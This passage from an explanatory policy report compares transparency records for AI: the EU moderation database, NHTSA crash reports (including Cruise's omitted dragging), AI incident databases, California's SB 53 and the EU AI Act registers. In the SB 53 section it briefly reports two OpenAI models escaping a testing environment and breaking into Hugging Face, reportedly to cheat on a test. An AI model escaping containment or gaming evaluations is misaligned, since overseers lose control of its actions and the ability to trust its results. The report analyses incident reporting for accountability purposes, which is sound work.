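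The worst problem is that the database includes neither content nor outcomes. Even if Plaza had carefully completed every field, a reader couldn't tell that it had made a mistake. Platforms do discover many of their mistakes. According to Commission figures in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*, users made 165 million appeals over two years, and platforms reversed 30% of the decisions, about 50 million. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People probably appeal when they have a good case, so these rates don't apply to moderation as a whole. But the reversed decisions may be the most informative in the database, and it does not mark them.

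The database also omits decisions to leave content online. If a woman reports a fake nude of herself and the platform refuses to remove it, the platform files nothing. The records could at best reveal wrongful removals, while most victims of Grok's images complained that the images were not removed.

### What another unit would cure

A summary for each platform avoids the problem of volume and can include appeals, user numbers and error rates. YouTube's report for late 2025 gives its software for moderating users' content an accuracy of 98.9% but a recall of 0.15%. If the recall figure is correct, the software misses about 998 of every 1,000 violations, and its accuracy is high only because most content is harmless, as with the welfare vendor's 98.4%. YouTube may have made a mistake in the form, but a regulator can now ask about the figure. One weakness of summaries is that the company still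 writes them. An analysis from HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues that they too fall short of real accountability for the moderation of illegal content.

One record per moderation system would remove much of the repetition. Platforms labelled about 1.6 billion of the latest statements as describing decisions made by software alone. The relevant facts in those cases are mostly about the software, such as what it is designed to detect, the confidence threshold for acting and how often it is wrong. A platform could describe each version once, give it a persistent identifier and include that identifier in every statement. If an update started removing photos of scars, outsiders could then see a jump in removals by the new version.

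Neither unit would let anyone see the scar. Publishing the posts would spread illegal material again and expose the people in it. Researchers could instead examine a random sample in confidence. Suppose they used the codes to choose 1,000 of Plaza's nudity removals, obtained the pictures and judged 50 of the removals wrong. That would suggest an error rate of about 5%, or half a million mistakes a year if Plaza removes ten million pictures a year.

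Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request such data from the largest platforms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the detailed rules, is now in force. To draw a fair sample, researchers would need a complete list of decisions, which the database would provide if every platform filed properly.

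## Crash reports and AI incident databases

Platforms in the EU must file a record whenever they remove a post, even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas incident reporting produces a record only after an AI system has harmed someone or come close. In the most developed American example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, has since 2021 required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Most other AI in the United States has no such requirement, so outsiders rely on databases that volunteers or software compile from the news.

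### What triggers a crash report

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions (as in a robotaxi), and Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and brake but requires a human driver to pay attention throughout.

A crash counts if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because its software handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. A car can also be involved in a crash without hitting anything, for example if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide.

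Whether the company must report the crash, and how fast, depends on the result:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within five days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
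| Less damage, but the car crashed alone or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the car | No report | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story it hasn't verified. A robotaxi operator will usually learn of a crash from its own car. A carmaker that sold someone a car with driver assistance may not learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains, so the best-informed carmaker may file the most reports.

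On the form, companies describe the vehicle, its movements before the crash, the damage and the worst injury, and they add a written narrative. They may ask NHTSA to keep three answers confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. An outsider trying to work out why the car crashed would most want these three answers. A company must justify each request and bracket the words in the narrative that it considers secret. NHTSA intends to publish everything else. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

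The 2025 amendment loosened the reporting rules. Companies previously had one day to report a serious crash and had to file an update on the tenth day. NHTSA also added the $1,000 threshold and dropped driver-assistance crashes in which the only listed consequence was a tow. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, mentions speculation that the new administration would repeal the order, but the order's basic structure survived. Excluding minor crashes probably removes more noise than evidence, but a fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect the narrower rules rather than safer cars.

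### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

According to the *Consent Order* that settled the case with NHTSA in 2024, Cruise gave the regulator a video showing the dragging the day after the crash. Its one-day report, filed later that day, did not mention the dragging. The ten-day report on 11 October also left it out, although the form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on 3 November.

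NHTSA therefore had the evidence from the first day, but anyone relying on the written reports would have thought that a human driver had caused a serious accident and that the robotaxi had only failed to stop in time. By the time Cruise corrected the record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already taken away its permit to run cars without drivers. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).

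The penalty for the incomplete reports was $1.5 million. California's utilities commission had separately fined Cruise $112,500, and General Motors reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to SFist (2024). When Cruise reviewed its older reports, it found four more that lacked necessary details about the crash or the software's role in it. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

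The settlement also required Cruise to send NHTSA regular reports that included the miles its vehicles drove in each zip code, material software updates, and known traffic violations, whether or not the police had issued a ticket. NHTSA had to ask for this information to supervise one company closely. The crash order supplies only part of the software version history, and it doesn't supply the mileage needed to calculate crash rates or a record of bad driving that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

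### A school bus in Atlanta

The lack of information about bad driving mattered again in 2025. In October NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, after video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software.

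The crash order did not require Waymo to report these incidents because the cars hadn't hit anyone. NHTSA notes in the order that it may also open investigations based on incidents that aren't crashes, but it has to hear about them from someone else. In this case, it heard from a person with a camera and a school district that had reason to watch its own buses. If NHTSA had relied on crash reports alone, it would have learned of the fault only after a car had hit a child.

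### Crashes per million miles

Suppose one robotaxi company drives 100 million miles in a year and reports 300 crashes, while another drives 2 million miles and reports 30. The second company's crash rate is five times as high (15 per million miles, compared with 3), but the crash counts alone would make the first look ten times as dangerous.

The crash order doesn't require companies to report miles driven. For Waymo's mileage, Mengesha and colleagues cite the company's posts on X, which announced 100 million fully autonomous miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026. Waymo's cars drove about as far in those seven months as in all the years before. If the crash rate had stayed the same, they would also have had about as many crashes. Even if the rate had fallen by a third, the new crashes would have equaled about two-thirds of the earlier total, and a reader who saw only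 the crash reports might conclude that the cars had become much more dangerous.

Waymo's posts are useful, but the company publishes them voluntarily and could stop. A company with a high crash rate has less reason to publish its mileage. Crash rates for driver assistance are even harder to work out, because a reader would need the miles customers drove with the feature on, which usually only the manufacturer could know.

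Crash rates for Waymo and human drivers are also hard to compare because Waymo has to report minor crashes, such as a scrape against a bollard, that most human drivers wouldn't report. A fair comparison would use crashes that both groups reliably report, such as those in which an air bag deployed. It would also use similar roads, since a total for a whole city mixes motorways with slow streets full of pedestrians. This may be why NHTSA wanted Cruise's miles by zip code.

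The crash count is also imperfect. NHTSA's crash data page warns that companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. If two companies report the same crash, NHTSA encourages them to mention the other report's number in the narrative but doesn't require it. Still, Mengesha and colleagues class vehicle crash filings with the best kind of evidence available on harm from AI, and the alternatives are clearly weaker.

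### From news story to database entry

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the best-known alternative, the AI Incident Database. The database's editors count something as an incident if an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit an article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one already in the database. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in 2026, it contained 1,460 incidents.

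The OECD runs a larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when the same count was made. The OECD classes an event as an incident if it caused actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a human rights violation, and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm. The Waymo school bus case would be a hazard by this definition, but could be an incident in the AI Incident Database, which includes near harms.

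Much of this difference in size comes from how the OECD combines articles. Software groups news stories about the same event, and language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. The software processes news in four-day windows, so it may treat related articles that appear further apart as separate events. Suppose a newspaper reports on 1 March that a chatbot encouraged a man to harm himself, his family sues on 20 March, and the company settles the following January. The AI Incident Database's editors could put all three stories under one incident, while the OECD's monitor might list three incidents.

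Mengesha and colleagues show how much this can matter. They looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it, and then estimated from other sources how often this happened in the United States:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories from the monitor's entries | 1 | 3 |
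| Estimated conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The monitor's 77 entries for 2025 yielded three distinct individual cases. Many of the other entries were reports on the same lawsuits or general articles about how chatbots respond to people in distress. The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but only six of its twelve entries for that year described what happened to a particular person. Of the other six, three covered safety tests and three were broader accounts, including OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

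The last two rows suggest that chatbots became safer per conversation while the databases recorded more incidents. The share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%, but three times as many people were having such conversations, so the number of bad responses still rose. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". Its probability in their simulation was only 59%, and most of the remaining probability was assigned to "unclassifiable".

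The totals in the millions are probably much too high, because they assume that chatbots fail in ordinary conversations as often as ChatGPT failed in OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests. The direction of change is more believable, since newer models did better on those tests. Either way, the sixfold rise in database entries could not have shown whether an individual conversation had become more or less dangerous.

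### Which incidents get in

Before an incident reaches a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to fit its definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six steps as a funnel. If half of the incidents that reached each step got through it, one in 64 would end up in the database.

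However, some incidents are more likely than others to enter a database. If an American chatbot's shocking reply goes viral, it is very likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a country where people don't speak English. The model penalises residents of certain postcodes for years, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the pattern.

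A few people also strongly influence what the AI Incident Database contains. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the database's incidents, and that most of the incidents involved systems from American companies. *From Incidents to Insights* adds that submitters send in only a tiny fraction of the incidents the media cover, almost all from English-language reports. The number of articles attached to an incident is a poor guide to how much attention it received. One prolific submitter said they stop looking for articles when new ones add no information, or when they run out of time.

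These biases affect research on companies too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors. The study excluded OpenAI because it didn't file with the securities regulator, although it was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. According to the study, incident databases over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world. OpenAI's count also reflects how many people use ChatGPT and how many journalists write about it, so it doesn't show how dangerous OpenAI is compared with other companies.

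*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480, after leaving out older incidents and then cases such as scams and copyright disputes that had little to do with its subject. A researcher who studies fraud would want the scams, but a broad definition of an incident means that most readers have to sort the records themselves. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that definitions, categories and reporting practices vary so much across the field that incidents are hard to compare.

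### Developers, deployers and versions

A reader who finds a relevant incident will want to know whose system it was and which version. The AI Incident Database has fields for the alleged developer and deployer, but not for the system's name. AIAAIC, a similar collection that its staff compile by hand, has a field for the name. Neither has a field for the version, so the only way to find out how often entries identify it would be to read them all.

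Journalists often don't know which version of a model was involved, and an article about a death may say only "ChatGPT". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that databases built from news also lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools a system used. Without these, a reader can sort incidents into broad types but can seldom establish what caused them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) adds that news-based collections miss the repairs companies make privately.

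The OECD has tried to standardise what a report should contain. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible questions from four existing schemes to 29, of which seven are mandatory. A person reporting an incident must give a title, a description, the link between the AI and the harm, the type of harm, its severity, supporting material, and information about themselves. The other questions, including those on the date and country, are optional.

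The resulting schemas differ most on the question of who and what was involved:

| Record | Developer or deployer | System name | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash report | Required | Required | Required, but may be confidential |
| AI Incident Database | Both, as alleged | No field | No field |
| AIAAIC | Both | Has a field | No field |
| OECD's monitor, as Perset and colleagues summarise it | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
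| OECD's common framework | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The OECD framework requires submitters to identify themselves but not the company behind the system, because anyone can submit a report, and someone who lost her benefits may not know who wrote the software. A mandatory question about the company would turn her away or make her guess. This reason doesn't apply to a company reporting on its own system, and Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more questions mandatory. The framework also has an optional question about how widely the system is used, from a pilot project to several countries. This is the closest it comes to a denominator, but the answers are too coarse to calculate an incident rate.

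So far the framework has produced little that outsiders can use. It is non-binding, according to the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*. The OECD planned to test it by letting people submit incidents directly to the monitor, but in 2026 Mengesha and colleagues still described the monitor as a collection of news stories.

Persistent identifiers would help with duplicate reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes giving each AI agent failure a permanent code, much as security researchers do for software vulnerabilities. Readers could then tell when two databases describe the same incident. To find every incident involving one version of a model, they would also need a code for that version.

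### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires developers to report some incidents themselves. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, developers have 15 days from discovery to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

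The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft or loss of control of a model if this results in death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators narrowed some categories in an earlier version of the bill to incidents "that actually result in harm".

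Within a year, in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on a test. The state decided that this did not meet the threshold for a report, because the rule on loss of control requires a death or an injury (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This resembles the school bus problem, except that with a frontier model there may be no second warning.

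The public learned about the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it. In August the company, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thought stricter rules might also hold back smaller competitors. That may be true, but it is a weak argument against reporting break-ins, which costs far less than preventing them.

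Even a qualifying incident would produce a short record. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in "a short and plain statement" and disclose whether it involved internal use of the model, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. The developer doesn't have to identify the model snapshot or report how much people use it.

Outsiders won't see these reports, which are exempt from public records requests (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). The state will publish only an annual summary without names, beginning in 2027. Developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a state portal, but the Cal OES page that introduces it, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no count of reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a review of the law's first year, concludes that California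 still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

In September, Mills (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may be trivial. Publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, but publishing a quarterly count of incidents by type and severity would not. Without that count, readers of the first annual summary won't be able to tell whether a low number means that few incidents happened or that few met the definition.

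New York will have a similar law from 2027, and the EU requires reports of serious incidents under its AI Act.

### One crash, and 150 refusals

Incident reporting directs attention to cases in which something has already gone wrong, which is a great advantage over a register that lists many low-risk systems such as spam filters. A regulator that has found a dangerous fault can sometimes act on a single case, without knowing how much the system has been used. Cruise's cars shared the same software, so one car that drove on with a woman underneath it was reason enough to recall 950. Denominators such as miles driven matter when people want to compare companies or follow a trend.

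Mandatory reports and news databases also fail in different ways. A company has to report even crashes that no journalist would cover, but it writes the account itself, and Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A journalist can contradict the company but may never hear about the crash. An investigator is better off with both sources, especially if she can also get physical evidence such as the video that Cruise gave NHTSA.

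Crash reports and AI incident databases help little when no individual can tell that anything happened. For example, a bank's loan software might refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group, but only 150 of every 1,000 equally creditworthy applicants from everyone else. At the lower rate, 150 of those 300 people would have got their loans. But each of them sees only their own refusal, which looks routine. Nobody may be able to identify the 150, either. If the software slightly raises the risk score of every applicant in the group, no single decision looks like a malfunction.

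The bank could report nothing and still comply with a rule that made it report every known incident, because it might not know of any. A journalist who interviewed ten of the rejected applicants would learn only that each had received a rejection letter. To find the harm, someone would have to count refusals by group and compare applicants with similar finances, much as Lighthouse Reports compared groups of welfare applicants in Amsterdam.

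Once somebody has done that, the AI Incident Database can record the result, with the bank as the alleged deployer and the study as the source. The entry may help a regulator in another country recognise the same software. But it won't appear until the study is published, perhaps years after the first unfair refusal.

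## The EU AI Act: several units in one law

Every record in the database of moderation decisions describes one decision, but the EU's AI Act requires separate records about models, systems, use cases, interactions, outputs and incidents, which go to different readers. The Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of those stages and changed several duties.

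### One purchase, thirteen disclosures

Suppose a public employment office starts using a new system called Kestrel in January 2028. A company with 400 employees, also called Kestrel, built it on Orrin, another company's general-purpose model. For each vacancy, the system ranks the office's jobseekers, and a caseworker sends the top ten to the employer. Jobseekers can ask Kestrel's chatbot questions, and staff use Kestrel to make pictures for posters.

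The Act treats Kestrel as high-risk because Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The list also covers certain uses in schools, welfare, policing and the courts. Safety components in regulated products such as medical devices form a second group of high-risk systems.

The articles in this table come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the national regulator is what the Act calls a market surveillance authority.

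| Disclosure | Unit | Who receives it | Does the public see it? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of Orrin (Article 53) | Model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No | 2 August 2025 |
| Information for companies that build on Orrin (Article 53) | Model | Kestrel | No | 2 August 2025 |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | Model | Everyone | Yes | 2 August 2025 |
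| Serious incidents and corrective measures, for the most capable models (Article 55) | Model and incident | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No | 2 August 2025 |
| Technical file (Article 11) | AI system | National regulator, on request | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Kestrel's register entry (Article 49) | AI system | Everyone | Yes | Unclear: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |
| The office's register entry (Article 49) | Use case | Everyone | Yes | Unclear, as above |
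| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Use case | National regulator | A summary | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use (Article 26) | Use case | Each jobseeker | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Output | The jobseeker who asks | No | Unclear, as above |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI (Article 50) | Interaction | Each user | No | 2 August 2026 |
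| Mark on generated pictures (Article 50) | Output | Anyone with a detector | Yes | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| Serious incident report (Article 73) | Incident | National regulator | No | Unclear, as above |

Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The postponed duties for high-risk systems in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

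### The model

Orrin's developer has to document the model's architecture, size, training, test results and energy use. The Transparency Index found that several companies withhold such facts from the public. Under Article 53, regulators can ask for them, but the developer doesn't have to publish them. Kestrel receives separate information about what the model can and can't do. The public gets only the summary of training content, which won't help a jobseeker find out how Orrin treats people like her.

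Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 fills in the details. It includes a standard form for documenting a model, and signatories keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years. Signatories also send the AI Office a safety report on each of their models that poses systemic risk, but they need to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The long system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish therefore remain largely voluntary in Europe, whereas California requires a public report.

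A company that follows the code can use it to show how it complies. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only a harmonised standard (a technical standard the EU has officially recognised) would create a legal presumption of compliance. As of that update, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since August 2026.

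### Kestrel's file and its register entry

Of the thirteen records, Kestrel's technical file is probably the most useful to an auditor. It must identify the version of the system, explain how the company used other firms' models, and give accuracy figures for the specific groups the system is meant to be used on. Because Kestrel is a "small mid-cap" company, the Digital Omnibus lets it fill in a simplified form instead. Either way, outsiders can't demand the file.

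They will be able to read Kestrel's entry in the EU register. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out its fields. They include:

- the provider's name and contact details
- the system's trade name and any other "unambiguous reference" that makes it traceable
- its intended purpose
- a concise description of its inputs and operating logic
- whether it is still on the market, and in which countries
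- the provider's declaration that it complies with the Act
- the instructions for use.

The last item may be more valuable than it sounds, because Article 13 requires the instructions to include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. A journalist could therefore get something like a good model card for the whole product, though the figures would still come from Kestrel's own tests.

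### The office's entry and impact assessment

Public bodies must also register their use of a high-risk system. If the office finds that Kestrel isn't in the register, Article 26 forbids it to use the system. Private companies don't have to register their use, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces a draft that would let them do so voluntarily. The register might therefore list the product behind a bank's loan decisions without naming the bank.

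The office's entry has only five fields. Two are for contact details, one is for the web address of Kestrel's entry, and two are for summaries of the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments.

For the second assessment, the office describes how and how often it will use Kestrel, who may be affected, what could go wrong, how staff will supervise the system, and how people can complain. The assessment is a forecast because the office must complete it before first using the system. Amsterdam's outdated entry for Smart Check shows the weakness of publishing only a forecast. The employment office must update its assessment if the facts in it change, but the register has no field for results, such as how many people of each age the office sent to employers.

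The Digital Omnibus lets the office refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. This saves work, and the regulator can look up the assessment. But a member of the public who finds the reference in the published summary may not be able to read the assessment itself.

### What a jobseeker can find out

Marta, who is 58, has applied for forty jobs through the office and has never reached the top ten. The office must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about her. The notice doesn't have to name Kestrel or include its address in the register.

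She can then invoke Article 86, and the office would have to explain what part Kestrel played and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on her and that she believes harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The office might reply that it only drew up a shortlist and that the employers made the decisions. American agencies can make a similar argument under the "principal basis" test. Marta could reasonably answer that an employer who never saw her name couldn't have chosen her.

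Even a good explanation covers only her own case. If the office told her she ranked low because her last relevant job ended nine years ago, she could dispute the date, but she couldn't tell whether the system treats older people worse.

The chatbot notice is even less informative. Kestrel must build the chatbot so that users know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Kestrel must also put a machine-readable mark on the pictures for the office's posters. If the office makes a realistic fake video of the mayor, the office itself must label it.

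The Commission wanted to give older generative systems until February 2027 to start marking their output. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a deadline of 2 December 2026 instead. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on the transparency rules by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). If the Commission finds a code on marking inadequate, it can impose common rules.

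Lawmakers did more than require marking for non-consensual sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems whose purpose is to make such material. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatably make it if the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions, so the ban seems to cover general tools like Grok as well as "nudify" apps.

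### Discrimination as a serious incident

Suppose the office counts its results at the end of 2028 and finds that, among jobseekers with similar qualifications, it sent 20% of younger people to an employer (1,600 of 8,000) but only 10% of people over 55 (200 of 2,000). At the younger group's rate, it would have sent another 200 older people.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on age discrimination in employment. Neither the American crash order nor California's law on frontier models covers comparable breaches. If Kestrel caused the gap and the gap is unlawful, the company must report it.

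The usual deadline is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the office notices the incident first, it must inform Kestrel and the regulator. The regulator must then pass any report about fundamental rights to the bodies that enforce those rights, such as an equality commission. None of these parties has to publish the report.

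Counting is difficult because Kestrel, which must monitor its product after selling it, may depend on the office for the data. The office knows its jobseekers' ages but may not know their ethnicity, an obstacle the invented welfare city also faced. In exceptional cases, a new Article 4a allows the office to collect and use such sensitive data if it can't detect bias in any other way. It must delete the data afterwards and give nobody else access.

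This removes a common legal excuse for not checking, though the article states that it creates no obligation to check. The ban on sharing would prevent a newsroom from obtaining the individual records, but the office could still run a journalist's tests itself and release the totals, as Amsterdam did.

The Digital Omnibus also changed how an equality commission gets documents under the Act. The commission now asks the national regulator, which must obtain them from Kestrel or the office if necessary. The commission can still ask Kestrel or the office directly if another law gives it that power. Otherwise, it depends on the regulator to act quickly.

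### When registration starts

The Digital Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 49, on registration, is in the fifth section, so it kept its original date of 2 August 2026. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that companies might therefore still have had to register by that date.

That is right on a literal reading. But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the first section and doesn't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. To register, a provider would also have to upload a declaration that its system meets requirements not yet in force. The later date makes more sense, though the text doesn't settle the question. The right to an explanation and the duty to report incidents under Article 73 have the same problem, since they kept their original date but apply only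 to high-risk systems.

The dispute over registration has little practical effect for now because the register does not exist yet. Henning reported that the Commission will set it up only in the second half of 2027. An apparent trial version is already online, and its help page, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, explains which documents a provider will need.

Other preparations are late too. In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU copy), the Commission blamed missing standards and guidance and delays in appointing national authorities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems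 are high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Guidance on monitoring products after sale is due by September 2027.

An exception for older systems may matter more than any of these delays. If Kestrel had launched its product two months earlier, in November 2027, and didn't significantly change the design afterward, the high-risk duties wouldn't apply to the employment office's use until 2 August 2030, a delay of more than two and a half years. This would be true even if the office bought its copy later, because the exception depends on when the first copy of that type and model went on sale or into use anywhere in the EU.

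Many systems that public bodies already use could therefore be missing from the register until 2030. The amended law sets a deadline of 2 August 2030 for public bodies' older systems, but the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page on the Act still gives 31 December 2030.

### Systems that providers judge not high-risk

Kestrel also sells a simple program that copies information from CVs into a standard form. Recruitment is a sensitive area, but under Article 6(3) a provider may conclude that such a system isn't high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exception never covers systems that profile people, so Kestrel couldn't use it for its ranking software.

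The original Act required providers to register these exempted systems anyway. The European Commission proposed dropping that duty and presented the change as reducing the burden on systems that do low-risk tasks in high-risk areas. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators feared it would create an enforcement loophole.

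Both sides had a point. Registering every program that reformats CVs would fill the register with entries of little use, and companies would have to pay to prepare them. But the provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. A company that wrongly exempted its ranking software would have avoided both the safeguards and a public record of its decision. A regulator may demand the provider's written assessment, but only if it knows the product exists.

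heise's *Omnibus AI Act* reports that the Council insisted on registration in every case. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* describes the compromise, under which providers must register exempted systems but supply less information. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

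They deleted two fields, one for a short summary of the provider's reasons and one for a list of the countries where the system is available. Statewatch's *Annex II* preserves the earlier wording. Readers will still see which condition the provider relies on, such as "narrow procedural task", but not why the provider thinks it applies.

The American inventory suggests that this loss matters, since critics of ELITE at least had an official explanation to dispute. The provider also saves little work, since it has to write the full assessment anyway and could summarise it in a paragraph. Without the list of countries, a regulator in Vienna can't search the register for exempted systems on sale in Austria.

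The office doesn't have to register its use of an exempted system. If it bought the CV program, the public could learn that the product exists but not that the office uses it.

### The closed part of the register

Providers and public bodies register high-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that the public can't see. Only the Commission and certain national regulators have access. The European Commission's *Article 49* also shortens the entries:

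| Entry | What the closed version omits |
|---|---|
| High-risk system, from the provider | Inputs and operating logic, certificates, declaration of compliance, instructions for use |
| Exempted system, from the provider | The condition that makes it "not high-risk" |
| Use by a public body | Summaries of both impact assessments |

There are good reasons to keep some of this information from the public, such as the risk that smugglers would use it to evade a border system. Those reasons justify restricting who can read an entry, but they don't explain why the regulators who can read it should get less information. Regulators can still demand the technical file, and the police must normally send them the results of the fundamental rights assessment, so the main effect of the shorter entries is to make it harder to spot which systems deserve a closer look.

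The secrecy also covers facts that would be little help to a smuggler, such as the supplier's name. If a European border force had used an app like Mobile Fortify, its entry would have been in the closed section, and the public couldn't have learned the vendor's name from it. *Article 71*, which covers how the register is run, doesn't require the European Commission to publish even the number of closed entries.

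Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, go into national registers instead. The Act doesn't require countries to make those registers public.

### Trade secrets

Article 78 requires regulators to request only the data they strictly need and to protect trade secrets, including source code, in anything they obtain under the Act. These confidentiality rules have applied since August 2025, well before most of the records they cover will exist.

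The article mainly limits what the regulator may pass on, and doesn't let Kestrel refuse to give the regulator its technical file. If a journalist asked for the file, the regulator would have to consider what to withhold, and would probably consult Kestrel. The register avoids this problem because the law makes its open section public, and its fields require only a "basic and concise" description of how a system works.

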